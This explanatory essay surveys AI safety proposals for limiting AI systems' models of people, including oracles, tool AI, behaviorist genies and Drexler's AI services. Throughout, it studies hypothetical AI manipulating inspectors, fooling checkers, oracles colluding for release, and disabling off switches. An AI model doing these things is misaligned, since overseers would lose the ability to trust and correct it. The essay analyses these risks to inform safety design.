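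The design also limits what people can ask. An automatic system has to be able to check the answer, so to find out whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment in the cases where they never see the oracle's prediction. After an erasure, they must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could foresee this and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred were erased, it would take about 100,000 questions to produce a thousand training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the machine uses for planning, so its users don't have to give up any real answers.

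An oracle of this kind could still benefit from fooling one reader, the automatic checker. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the checker can't be manipulated. Knowing about software would help the oracle fool the checker more than knowing about people would.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The *low-bandwidth oracle* receives its reward after people have read the answer, so it still has an incentive to manipulate them. Its designers rely on restricting it to a fixed list of answers, none of which they think could lead to its release. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no.

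Suppose the list contains five companies and the question is whose shares will rise most next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

*R* = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the chosen company's eventual rank. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

Suppose that without an announcement Company A would rise by 4 percent, Company B by 3 percent and the other three by less than 2 percent. Investors rush to buy whichever company the oracle names, which adds two percentage points to that company's rise. The oracle then gets the full reward of 1 for naming either A or B, because B would rise by 5 percent and beat A if named. The reward gives it no reason to prefer the company that would have won anyway. If an announcement added only half a point, B would still lose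 to A, and only A would earn the full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions like the one in this second case, which they call "top answer preserving" because the best answer is the same whether or not it is announced.

Answers that are harmless individually can become dangerous in combination. One yes-or-no answer a day for a year adds up to 365 bits, enough for about 45 characters of ordinary text, and a short sentence might be enough to persuade somebody. The designers therefore have to build an oracle that optimizes only the reward for its next answer, not what a long series of answers could achieve.

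Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose the designers trust no message longer than five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can't check either half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when the message gets them released.

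Neither design requires the oracle to be ignorant of people, and some uses require it to understand them. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking which of several research projects to fund. The users fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which they may judge subjectively. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect the method to work for many such questions, as long as the oracle is intelligent enough and understands its users well enough to foresee how they will respond. An oracle that predicts how people will judge a research project contains the kind of human model that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

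The counterfactual design works only if the oracle's goal is to earn the reward its designers chose. If training accidentally gave it the goal of being released for its own sake, it would have an incentive to put manipulative messages into the answers that people read. A fixed list of answers would still limit what it could say. Keeping it ignorant of its readers would also help, so withholding knowledge remains useful as a second safeguard even after designers have corrected the rewards.

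### A tool that reports and does not act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that much of this worry came from imagining the wrong kind of machine. He argued about it in a phone call and a series of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and who supported the work of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

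Karnofsky reasoned that if a computer can calculate how the world will respond to different actions, its designers can have it report the results without acting on them. He sketched a two-line program in which one line predicts what will happen, given some data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints the prediction. He compared it to Google Maps, which shows a route that the user can change but doesn't drive the car.

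Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might be dangerous. A superintelligence might, for instance, turn the planet into computing hardware to check its answer. He also thought that such a system would be unstable, because somebody could attach a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked it what to do next and then did it. In his example, the program asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere as far as possible. He added that a machine built only to report might still have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the probability that its answer is true, the same goal that makes an oracle say 10.5 when the honest answer is 6.

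Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a program with a strange goal.

Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps understates how much knowledge of people his tool would need. A route planner needs data on roads and distances, and some data on when other people drive. But Karnofsky imagined giving his tool the goal to "become powerful," and whether a plan for gaining power succeeds depends almost entirely on how allies, rivals and the public respond. To make good plans of this kind, a program would have to predict human behavior extremely well, even if it only printed the results.

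Whether the knowledge would have to come from human text is a separate question, and here AI has not developed as Karnofsky expected. He expected people to understand general intelligence and write the algorithm themselves, as he thought they had usually done with superhuman programs, including chess programs. People who wrote the algorithm that way might have been able to choose fairly precisely which facts to give it. But six years later AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules, and language models learned about people from human writing without anyone deciding which facts they should learn.

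Karnofsky made his case publicly in a 2012 essay on the Singularity Institute. His *tool AI* works out which action would best achieve a goal and summarizes the result in a user-friendly way, whereas an *agent* would carry out the action. Yudkowsky replied the same year that such a planner would still need much of the safety work that an agent needs.

A tool needs to know something about its user to write a user-friendly summary. A plan to eliminate a disease would have millions of consequences, and a report listing them all would be unreadable. The tool has to leave out nearly all of them, so it needs some way to tell which ones the user would care about. If its designers reward it for summaries that users approve of, it will learn what people like to hear, and may also learn which omissions they don't notice.

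A designer can avoid modeling the user when the user knows in advance what to ask for. An engineer who wants a bridge can ask for the bridge's cost, its weight and the load at which it would collapse, and the tool can report those figures without knowing anything about the engineer. People who want a plan to eliminate a disease would also want to hear about anything in it that would horrify them, but they can't list all of that beforehand.

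## How did limited-task AGI lead to a design that leaves minds out?

Writing on Arbital in the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky started from the idea that a machine with a limited job needs only the abilities that the job requires. If the job was material engineering, such as building machines out of molecules, he thought designers might be able to leave out most of the machine's understanding of people. He was looking for a task that required little understanding of psychology but would also remove the danger from other AI projects.

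### Painting the cars pink

According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a task AGI's orders are limited in that each can be completed with a bounded amount of effort, and more effort doesn't make it any more complete. Bostrom called such AGIs genies and contrasted them with a *sovereign*, an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own authority. Oracles also count as task AGIs.

Yudkowsky expected a task AGI to be easier to make safe than a sovereign, for four reasons. It can ask its user what an ambiguous order means, before or during the work. Its designers can limit its power to what the task needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Each of its tasks has an end. And it is easier to describe a cure for cancer that doesn't kill the patients than to describe everything people value. He thought these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly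 difficult" to "insanely difficult."

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) used the example of a machine ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It could go wrong by painting everything that might be a car, or by using white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. If its designers told it to keep its side effects small, it might alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the new color.

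In another of his examples, one user holds up strawberries and other objects in front of a camera, and a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The designers want the machine to learn to find strawberries, but the goal "get the button pressed" fits the training equally well. A machine that learned this second goal might study the person at the button and find some other way to make him press it. Yudkowsky suggested tying the goal to the relation between the object and the button, without going through the person. Keeping the machine from modeling that person in detail would make it harder for the machine to manipulate him, though it could still have the wrong goal.

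In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky summed up the general approach as "don't run the search." A machine that never looks for ways to manipulate its users is safer than one that looks for them and then, if all goes well, rejects them.

### An achievement large enough to matter

A machine can be so limited that it is safe but useless, like the rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it in Arbital's *Pivotal act*. Even a useful, safe machine does not by itself stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the limited machine to perform a *pivotal act*, a use of AI that changes the world enough to end the immediate danger from other AI projects. Arbital's broader definition covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later.

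Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. An act that raised the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent would be welcome but not pivotal. Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it would not be pivotal either, because it would not change the mix of aces.

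This standard rules out some very safe machines. Arbital describes an oracle that can output only proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so nobody reads anything that could manipulate them. But nobody has found a theorem for which knowing that it can be proved would be enough to save the world.

Arbital's main example of a sufficient act uses a machine that understands matter extremely well but barely understands minds. Its operators order it to build a device that scans human brains and simulates them on a computer. They use the device to copy fifty researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster than life. The copies get about 27 years to work on AI safety for each day that passes outside the simulation, and more than eight centuries for each month. The copies might still fail, but they would no longer be racing everyone else.

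The finished device would contain many minds, which makes it an odd example of leaving minds out. The machine is supposed to copy a brain without interpreting it, as a photocopier copies a letter. Arbital adds that the machine must work out how to do this without simulating whole brains as tests, but it is hard to see how it could check that it had succeeded. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, called a simulation adequate if using it in place of the original loses almost none of the value that people expected. That standard depends on what people want from the copy. A small error in one chemical signal might make no difference, while an equally small error in another might make a copied researcher psychotic. The operators would have to tell the machine which errors matter, and they may not know. Shah later doubted more generally that an AI without human models could carry out a pivotal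 act.

### The behaviorist genie

A behaviorist genie may model minds only in the ways its designers have approved. Arbital explains the name by referring to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the period when scientists thought it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside a mind. If food followed a rat's last fifty presses of a lever, a strict behaviorist predicts that the rat will press it again, without considering what the rat thinks. The genie would reason about people in much the same way.

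Yudkowsky first called the idea a "Butlerian genie," after a commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. He then tried "mindblind" before settling on "behaviorist." The restriction also changed. Early versions said the AI should not model minds "overly well," which limits the models' accuracy. The later definition lists permitted models, which is easier to check because a designer can inspect a model before using it but can learn how accurate it is only afterward. Yudkowsky was editing Arbital's article on mind crime by December 2015, and by February 2017 *Limited AGI* listed behaviorism among the ways to limit an AGI.

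The complete list of dangers on Arbital has four entries:

- mind crime, which is moral harm that a machine does through its own computations
- deceiving and manipulating the programmers
- recursive self-improvement, in which a machine redesigns itself to be a better designer and then repeats the process
- modeling distant, hostile superintelligences

The restriction would make manipulation harder because the genie would lack the knowledge of his masters that Vinge's prisoner had. Self-improvement is on the list because the restriction may cover the genie's own mind, and a machine that can't reason in detail about minds would have more trouble designing a better one. Arbital claims only that this would make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible," since a genie that was very good at engineering could still build itself faster chips.

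The danger from distant superintelligences is by far the most speculative. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a remote superintelligence that simulates many copies of an AI on Earth. If there were 999 copies and the AI couldn't tell whether it was the original or one of them, it might conclude that it was probably a simulation. It would then think that the keystrokes it had attributed to its programmers probably came from the superintelligence. If its goals referred to whoever caused the keystrokes, it would have a reason to serve the superintelligence instead.

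This can happen without any signal reaching Earth, because the AI only has to reason about the superintelligence in enough detail, perhaps while considering why nobody has seen any aliens. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* points out that no known task for a limited AI requires such reasoning, and recommends designing the first AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. That seems sensible even if the scenario is very unlikely, because the restriction doesn't make an AI worse at building molecular devices.

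### Mind crime

Bostrom suggested the term *mindcrime* for harm that takes place inside a computer. Arbital's *Mindcrime* introduces the idea with a model of an airplane. A rough model needs little more than the plane's shape, mass and engine power. A model good enough for engineers also simulates the air flowing over the wings, so its computations start to resemble a flight.

A very accurate model of a man called Fred might similarly have to carry out something like Fred's thinking. If such thinking is enough for consciousness, the model is a person, though it needn't be Fred or believe that it is. An AI trying to predict an unhappy Fred might run a million versions of him and erase each one when the evidence counted against it. It could do this while behaving perfectly toward everyone outside its models.

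Such harm could be enormous, because an AI could run many models of each living person. A thousand models of each of eight billion people would total eight trillion models. Arbital warns that even mundane tasks could lead an AI to model people, since following the directions on a toaster oven means working out what their writer intended. But an efficient AI might never simulate individuals, because it can often predict people well enough from probabilities.

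One remedy is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that examines a program and answers either "not a person" or "don't know." The test must never clear a program that is a person, but it must clear enough useful programs for the AI to do its work. One reader, Bogdan Butnaru, pointed out that it must also avoid creating a person while it examines the program. Philosophers disagree about which programs would be conscious, so nobody knows what the test should look for. Forbidding particular kinds of model isn't enough, because a large enough simulation of gravity could contain a computer that runs a person, and an AI forbidden to model people directly might look for the next best way to model them.

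A behaviorist genie would avoid much of this difficulty. Its designers could limit its models of people to ones so simple that hardly anyone would think them conscious, such as a table of reaction times. The designers wouldn't need to know exactly where consciousness begins, as long as the models stayed well short of it.

### Two ways to build one

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* outlines two broad designs. In the first, the machine may be able to modify itself, but it checks each modeling problem before working on it. If a problem requires modeling a mind, the machine must choose a model from the approved class. The designers might allow a slightly richer model of themselves so that the machine could understand their intentions, but not one good enough for it to manipulate them.

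The machine would have to detect whenever it was modeling people, including when it was modeling one of the many things that people partly affect, such as the price of copper or the height of a river below a dam. The restriction would also have to remain in force after every change the machine made to itself.

The second design is a machine that starts with little ability to model people and does not gain more. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a system that gets its power from running algorithms people understand on a very large number of computers. Its builders continuously monitor what it is doing and which problems it is trying to solve. They approve each subject it works on and never allow it to study its programmers' weaknesses.

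This could take an impractical amount of labor. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine that asks to model people in some new way once a second, with a person checking every request. If each check took one minute, sixty people would have to be working at all times, or 180 over three daily shifts.

The watchers would also have to look outside the machine for models of people, because a machine that had no good way to model people internally might write a separate program to do it. Arbital compares this to how people, who cannot redesign their own brains, built calculators to do arithmetic in a way their brains don't.

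Yudkowsky assumed that the builders could understand both how such a machine's algorithms worked and what it was representing. Developers of today's neural networks know the training algorithm but can interpret only part of what a network has learned, so they could not confirm that a network trained on human text had stayed within an approved class of models. They also could not simply turn down its ability to model people. As Yudkowsky observed in *Limited AGI*, an AGI has no separate handcrafted module for each subject.

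### A molecular gripper and its operators

Yudkowsky returned to behaviorism in a list of design principles for a limited AI. He wrote the list for a work of fiction, as he explained in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, and a reader posted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. The list pairs behaviorism with "domaining," the principle that the machine should learn only what its task requires and try to think about separate subjects separately. For example, it shouldn't reason about its operators while it works out how to build the head of a molecular manipulator.

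Suppose the operators ask the genie for a molecular gripper that can place single atoms on a surface. Most of the work is chemistry and mechanics, but the operators test each prototype and type in the measurements. These don't quite match the genie's predictions, partly because the operators shake the instrument when they walk past and occasionally mistype a number.

A genie of the first design would recognize that people are involved and choose from its approved models. One of these might represent footsteps as vibration during working hours, and another might represent data-entry errors as random, with one entry in a hundred wrong. With these models, the genie could ask for measurements at night and for someone to enter every figure twice, without needing to know what the operators think of the gripper.

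But the operators may also want the gripper to work, and so repeat disappointing measurements while accepting encouraging ones. No approved model can represent this, because the errors depend on what the operators hope to see. The genie's predictions therefore stay wrong, and it looks for another explanation. It might find that the numbers fit if the instrument drifts upward whenever a design looks promising. The genie would then have a model of its operators' hopes, labeled as instrument drift, and could use it to predict which faults they were likely to overlook.

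A monitor of the second design would probably approve a request to model instrument drift. Domaining would help somewhat, because the part of the machine that designs the gripper would have no access to the model of the instrument. The operators could do better by having the instrument record its own measurements, which would keep their hopes from influencing the data. This is easy for an atomic gripper but harder for any task in which the machine has to predict people.

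### What the restriction would cost

Yudkowsky called behaviorism "a very severe restriction." Arbital concedes that it would rule out several obvious ways to make progress on value identification, the problem of getting an AI to grasp what people want, even when they want only a single task done. A genie ordered to cure cancer might find a drug that works but permanently destroys the sense of taste. If the genie can't model what patients care about, its operators have to anticipate the loss of taste or notice it in the genie's report.

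Most other safety problems would remain too, including *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that most smart AIs would resist changes to their goals, because an AI is less likely to achieve its current goal if somebody replaces that goal. A behaviorist genie would be bad at talking people out of shutting it down, but it could still disable its off switch.

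Yudkowsky nevertheless considered it one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build but still useful. He acknowledged that other genies might be easier to build, or that there might be no class of models that was both useful and safe.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who preferred AI systems that learn from people how to behave, thought the idea was so unlikely to matter that researchers could leave it until they had run out of urgent problems. In comments on Arbital, he said it would be shocking if people accepted such a "massive efficacy hit" for safety. He could imagine it only in a very well-coordinated world, or after a well-coordinated group had taken over. He also thought that a machine that was under control until it started thinking about people would have a "super scary bug," which would probably cause trouble in some other way.

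An engineer who isn't sure she has found every fault in a machine has good reason to limit the harm the remaining faults can do, though Christiano is right that leaving models of humans out of the machine wouldn't fix them. The restriction is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent outweighs its drawbacks, but Christiano thought it had large drawbacks and would prevent little harm.

The two men also disagreed about whether a machine can carry out orders well without predicting the people who give them. In their exchange on Arbital, Christiano proposed taking a safe genie and changing only how it consults its user. The altered genie would usually act on a prediction of the user's answer and only occasionally ask the user. He argued that the altered genie could fail catastrophically only if its prediction was wrong or the original would have failed too. He thought the original would be at a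 great disadvantage because it had to keep asking. If its users needed AI help to answer each question, and that help raised ten more questions, they would face a thousand questions after three rounds.

Yudkowsky replied that it is probably much easier to get a machine to make a burrito with few side effects, and to report any large ones, than to get it to predict everything its users would think about the burrito. He also worried that a machine searching for plans its users would approve might find one that would kill them but that they would approve by mistake.

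Part of Christiano's case actually supports a behaviorist genie. He argued that even very weak models of people are enough to avoid most of the really bad failures, since it takes little understanding of psychology to know that users don't want to die. Designers could include such a weak model in the approved class. The genie would still have to ask about subtler matters, so it would be slow, but it might not be especially dangerous.

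### The temptation to misuse it

A task AGI also gives great power to whoever directs it. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* considers the possibility that these people will use it to make themselves "God-Emperors." They face this temptation for as long as they have the machine, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during development.

Appointing overseers may only transfer the temptation to them. Arbital therefore recommends requiring both the programmers and the overseers to agree before the machine carries out a task. This agreement has to be necessary in practice. If the overseers could rebuild the technology in a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' veto would just delay them by about a month.

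A behaviorist genie would be less useful than other task AGIs to a tyrant who wanted propaganda or a list of likely rebels, but it could still design weapons. It also could not recognize that an order was monstrous, as a machine with a good grasp of human values might.

Even well-meaning users who planned a pivotal act would intend to change everyone's future without asking. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that it would be safer for many institutions to bring about the same result together, because one laboratory's plan to do it alone would worsen relations between laboratories and militaries. The essay acknowledges that such cooperation would be very difficult to achieve.

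## Can AI services do engineering without understanding people?

AI services can do a good deal of engineering without understanding people, but some part of the project has to find out what the customers want. Drexler separated these two kinds of work in 1986, about thirty years before Yudkowsky described the behaviorist genie. In 2015, Drexler sketched an engineering system whose design components would know almost nothing about people. By 2019, he wanted AI services to know a lot about people and relied mainly on their narrow tasks to keep them safe.

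### Technical AI and social AI

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler distinguished *technical AI*, which deals with the physical world, from *social AI*, which deals with human minds. Technical AI leads toward automated engineering and science, and social AI toward machines that pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by exchanging typed messages with both. One system could have both abilities.

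Drexler thought researchers might gain more from technical AI because he expected automated engineering to do more to speed up technology, and thought it might be easier to build. Safety was not among his reasons. A machine that designs aircraft can use any way of thinking that works, without having to imitate human knowledge and intelligence as it would to pass the Turing test.

His best example was EURISKO, a program built by Douglas Lenat and others at Stanford University. It used rules of thumb to search for better designs and better rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat entered it in the national tournament of a futuristic naval war game. He gave the program the game's two hundred pages of rules and a battle simulator. EURISKO designed and tested fleets all night, and in the morning Lenat threw out the poor ones. The other players laughed at the fleet he entered, but it won every round. A different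 fleet won in 1982 under new rules, and the organizers told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered and won again.

Nobody connected with EURISKO had played the game before the first tournament. The program helped beat human players by learning about fleets rather than about its opponents. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit, though, so the program did not win alone. EURISKO also showed that cheating doesn't require knowledge of people. One of its rules of thumb reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable idea.

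At the end of the chapter, Drexler described dangers from both kinds of AI. He compared social AI to terrorists and demagogues, who do great damage with merely human intelligence, and he warned that technical AI could suddenly give one side a massive military lead. Leaving knowledge of people out of an AI would reduce only the first danger.

### Specialists that know only their subject

Drexler came closest to proposing AI without human models in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his scenario, developers have an AI that can build better AIs, but they can't tell what knowledge it contains. Nobody has found a full solution to the dangers, and there is strong pressure to use the AI anyway.

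He suggested giving this AI a particular job, which was to rewrite an AI so that it was as small as possible but could still learn. MDL stands for *minimum description length*, the smallest number of bits that can specify a system. In simplified form, the operation is

improve(*builder*, *original*, *test*) → *product*

The *builder* is the AI that rewrites another AI, the *original*. The *test* combines a range of learning tasks with a penalty for size. Facts take up space, and a good learner can reacquire them when needed, so the smallest product that passes the test should contain very few facts. Drexler compared this product to an infant, who can learn any language but is born without a vocabulary.

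Developers would then teach different subjects to separate copies and keep track of what each copy had learned. One copy might learn to design hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about language or politics. The developers could also restore it to a saved state after every job to erase anything it had learned about the customer.

This proposal partly answers the worry that a clever machine could work out whatever its makers withheld. A machine that had never seen any human language could not tell whether its makers spoke English, Chinese or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. But Drexler admitted that if the lessons included informal knowledge of the world, it could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much more the machine would infer.

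In the appendix he applied the method to engineering. Users talk to a "chat-and-sketch-bot" that can use their language and the vocabulary of their branch of engineering. A second component turns the resulting diagrams and tables into a physical specification, and a third turns physical descriptions back into something the bot can explain. Separate components that don't talk to people do the engineering. Some generate designs, others test them in simulation, and a curator stores the best ones in a catalog for later use.

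Such a division would make Vinge's "helpful advice" harder to produce. A component that designs cooling systems might be able to hide a radio transmitter in one, but it would have no information about what inspectors tend to overlook. Any such information would have to come from the bot, which couldn't design the transmitter itself, through specifications that people can read. However, Drexler wrote that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" in themselves, because somebody could combine safe specialists into a system with dangerous abilities.

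### General intelligence without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended the idea of specialists to AI as a whole. An AI service performs a task, such as translating a letter or recognizing a face, with limited time and resources. Research and development, including AI research, also consists of tasks. As services take over more of these tasks, AI improves faster, without any one system having to redesign itself.

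In Drexler's account, services would eventually be able to develop a new service for nearly any task. He called this *comprehensive AI services* and considered it a form of general intelligence. In slides for a workshop that month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that "comprehensive" in the name plays the same role as "general" in AGI. He described his account there as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive." He thought AI was already developing this way and that it should.

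Drexler's argument depends on separating learning from competence. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he observed that we call children intelligent because they can learn and experts intelligent because they can solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to learn would still be an expert. A company could likewise use one system to learn bridge design, then sell a finished bridge-design system that doesn't learn from its customers.

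Some services would still be agents. A self-driving car has to plan and act, but it is responsible only for completing a journey, not for the future of transport. Rohin Shah, who later discussed human models with Garrabrant, summarized Drexler's 210-page report, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. He concentrated on the early chapters, which he found more important for understanding the core model. Drexler discusses in later chapters what services should know about people.

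### Dividing up a transit project

Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system example shows which services would need human models. If a city divided the project among six services, they might need the following knowledge.

| Service | Job | Knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|
| Ground survey | Map rock and water along possible routes | Almost none |
| Tunnel and track design | Produce structures and timetables that meet the specification | The size of passengers, how hard a train can brake while they stand |
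| Costing | Estimate the price of each design | Wages and working hours |
| Travel forecasting | Predict how many people would use each line | How people weigh time, fares and changes of train |
| Public consultation | Explain the options and collect comments | Language, local concerns, what readers misunderstand |
| Review | Look for faults and likely objections | What residents would mind, what mistakes planners make |

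The first three services could work from a few measurements, which would fit within the approved models of a behaviorist genie. Travel forecasting needs a real model of behavior, but perhaps only of crowds, because it has to predict how many passengers would avoid a route with an extra change, not what any one of them is thinking. Consultation and review need much richer models, because a resident who writes that a station will "change the character of the street" may be worried about noise, rents or strangers.

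Knowledge of people can still affect the engineering when the services are separate. Suppose the design service produces 1,000 layouts, the consultation service predicts how much of the public would approve of each, and the city builds the layout with the highest prediction. The city has then used a model of approval to select the design, even though the design service doesn't contain one.

The choice can go wrong even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. Suppose the layouts' true approval and the prediction errors follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The winning layout will have a predicted approval about 23 points above average. On average, half of that lead is error, so the layout's true approval will be only 11 or 12 points above average. If the consultation service learned from people's reactions to earlier plans, it will also repeat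 some of the public's mistakes, such as liking a handsome drawing of a station that is too small.

The city could reduce this problem by using predicted approval only to reject layouts that people would hate, and choosing among the rest on other grounds. Drexler mostly recommended limited uses like this. In his account of design services, models of human concerns help to catch important considerations that might be overlooked and to rule out options with very bad side effects.

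### Why Drexler welcomed models of people

Drexler accepted that limiting what an AI knows is one way to limit what it can do. But he thought that some tasks need broad knowledge of the human world, and that such knowledge is safe if the task is narrow. His main example was translation, where an AI does better if it understands the subject of the text, such as human motives in a novel or chemistry in a textbook. In the 2018 talk he said he would like a translator that knew "everything about the world and everything about human beings," though it would still only take in text and put out text.

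He thought the same of "engineering urban transportation systems," which he listed among the tasks where broad knowledge would be valuable and not threatening in itself.

Drexler trusts the translator because training would reward it for good, efficient translations, so any computation it spent on other plans would be wasted. Strong pressure for efficiency should therefore remove such plans. This is plausible for large schemes that take a lot of computation. But a habit of making one side's letters sound slightly more hostile might take almost none, and the developers would have to notice it in the translations before they could penalize it. A translator that understood people well would be better at making such changes unnoticed.

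Drexler went further and proposed services whose purpose was to model people. Given a description of an action or event, the services would predict whether people would care about it and whether they would approve, disapprove or disagree with one another. The services could learn this from news, fiction, advice columns, court records and sitcoms. Members of the public could then try to find strange cases that the services got wrong, and developers could use those mistakes to train them.

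Such a model could help with a standard worry about powerful AI. The safety researcher Nate Soares had described a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps people to use as test subjects. A model trained on a few newspapers would predict that people would object. But a model of approval evaluates only the consequences described to it, so another service would first have to predict the kidnapping and describe it. The model would not help with a drug that destroyed the sense of taste if nobody had foreseen that effect.

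Drexler thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. When a model predicted that people would care about something but could not reliably predict whether they would approve, the service could ask a person. This is close to the altered genie that Christiano had described to Yudkowsky.

He also doubted that the world could avoid building such models. People want to predict human desires, he said, if only "to sell you products or brainwash you in politics." That is a good reason to expect human models to exist somewhere, but it doesn't justify putting one into a service that designs tunnels.

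### Advice with no reward for persuasion

A service that gives advice needs to know something about its clients, and Drexler saw that it might use this knowledge to manipulate them. Like Armstrong and O'Rourke, he tried to remove the reward for manipulation and left the knowledge in place.

Let *V* be the value of the result if a client follows the advice, and *p* the probability that the client follows it. If ignored advice has no effect, an adviser that is rewarded for results can expect

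*p* × *V*

Suppose an AI adviser proposes a plan that would save a city $100 million. If it describes the plan honestly, the mayor has a 50 percent chance of accepting it, so the expected savings are $50 million. If hiding the risk of delays raises that chance to 90 percent, the expected savings rise to $90 million.

Drexler proposed rewarding the adviser for the value of the result *given that* the client follows the advice. That value is $100 million whether or not the adviser hides the risk, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding it. The adviser could also offer several plans with different costs and benefits and let the mayor choose.

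The argument works for one client but needs more care when there are many. Suppose developers score the adviser on the average result among the cities that follow its advice. The adviser could improve its score by making the plan sound so daunting that only the best-run cities try it. To prevent this, the developers would have to score what the plan would do for every city, including those that reject it. They would have to rely on predictions for the cities that reject it, because nobody can observe the result there.

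Drexler worried instead that customers might prefer the manipulative adviser. If developers compete for users, the most popular advice may be the most appealing rather than the most useful, just as false news stories often attract the most attention. His method shows developers how to build an honest adviser but gives them no commercial reason to.

### Would services be competitive?

Drexler nevertheless expected services to compete well with general agents, partly because they resemble the way companies already develop software. A translation service doesn't need to include the systems used to develop new AI. Its developers can test a finished version thoroughly before releasing it, then combine data from every copy in use to make the next one. In biomedical research, different people already run experiments, review proposals and treat patients, and Drexler saw no clear technical advantage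 in having one AGI do all of this.

Human review might seem too slow to keep up with AI. *Engines of Creation* describes an imagined machine the size of a coffee mug that does a year of an engineer's design work every ten seconds. If a reviewer spent an hour on one year's output, the machine could do another 360 years' work in that time.

In 2019 he answered that people don't have to take part in every step. They can set the aims of basic AI research and watch its results from outside without slowing it down. In design work, finding out what people want is part of the job, so time spent on it isn't wasted. He accepted that machines that act without waiting for people would have an advantage in missile defense and financial trading. But long-term strategy usually allows time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest good options for people to choose from.

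These arguments are much stronger for dividing up tasks than for dividing up knowledge. Drexler expected a module for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics, and one for the history of chemistry to benefit from models trained on general history. He thought the best boundaries between such modules would be soft, and that developers would choose them to improve performance rather than to restrict what any part could do. The specialists in his 2015 report, by contrast, learn only what their teachers choose to give them. If a tunnel-design system works even slightly better with access to a model of passengers, developers in a race will probably give it that access.

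In 2018, an audience member asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful than a system with only one of them. Drexler replied that he didn't find it coherent to train one system on everything in the world. It would have to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot, and he asked what the reward would be and why anyone would consider that one task.

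Much of the answer to Drexler's question is now clear from language models. Predicting the next word is one task, but a network that does it well enough on enough text learns both organic chemistry and ancient Greek. Developers still sell the result as services for translation, programming or customer support, so Drexler was largely right about the products. But many of these services share a network that has learned about people. Telling a chemistry assistant to discuss only chemistry narrows its task without removing that knowledge. Developers who wanted the specialized systems of 2015 would have to train them separately on carefully chosen material and give up the advantage of starting from a general model.

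## What safety benefits did the 2019 argument claim?

Kumar and Garrabrant claimed two main benefits for an AI without human models. People could trust their own checks of its work more, and a mistake by its builders would be less likely to lead to the worst outcomes. They also claimed two smaller benefits, which concern what might arise inside a machine that models people.

Garrabrant later said that Kumar wrote the essay after hearing him argue the case. The two men did not present their arguments as decisive, and they included a section on the difficulties of avoiding human models.

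### Checking the machine's work

Their main example is an AGI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its builders aren't certain that it is safe but are confident enough to try it, so they run it on an isolated computer with data about an invented city, then with data about stranger cities to see how it copes. The designs look sensible, and the AGI supplies arguments and measurements to support them. The builders must then decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

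Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more readily if the AGI had produced them without modeling humans. The group wants a transit system that works well, but its inspectors can only check whether a design looks good to them. An AGI that can predict their approval may produce designs that suit the inspectors better than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this error, rather than excellent designs that look terrible, because a design only has to pass the inspectors' judgment.

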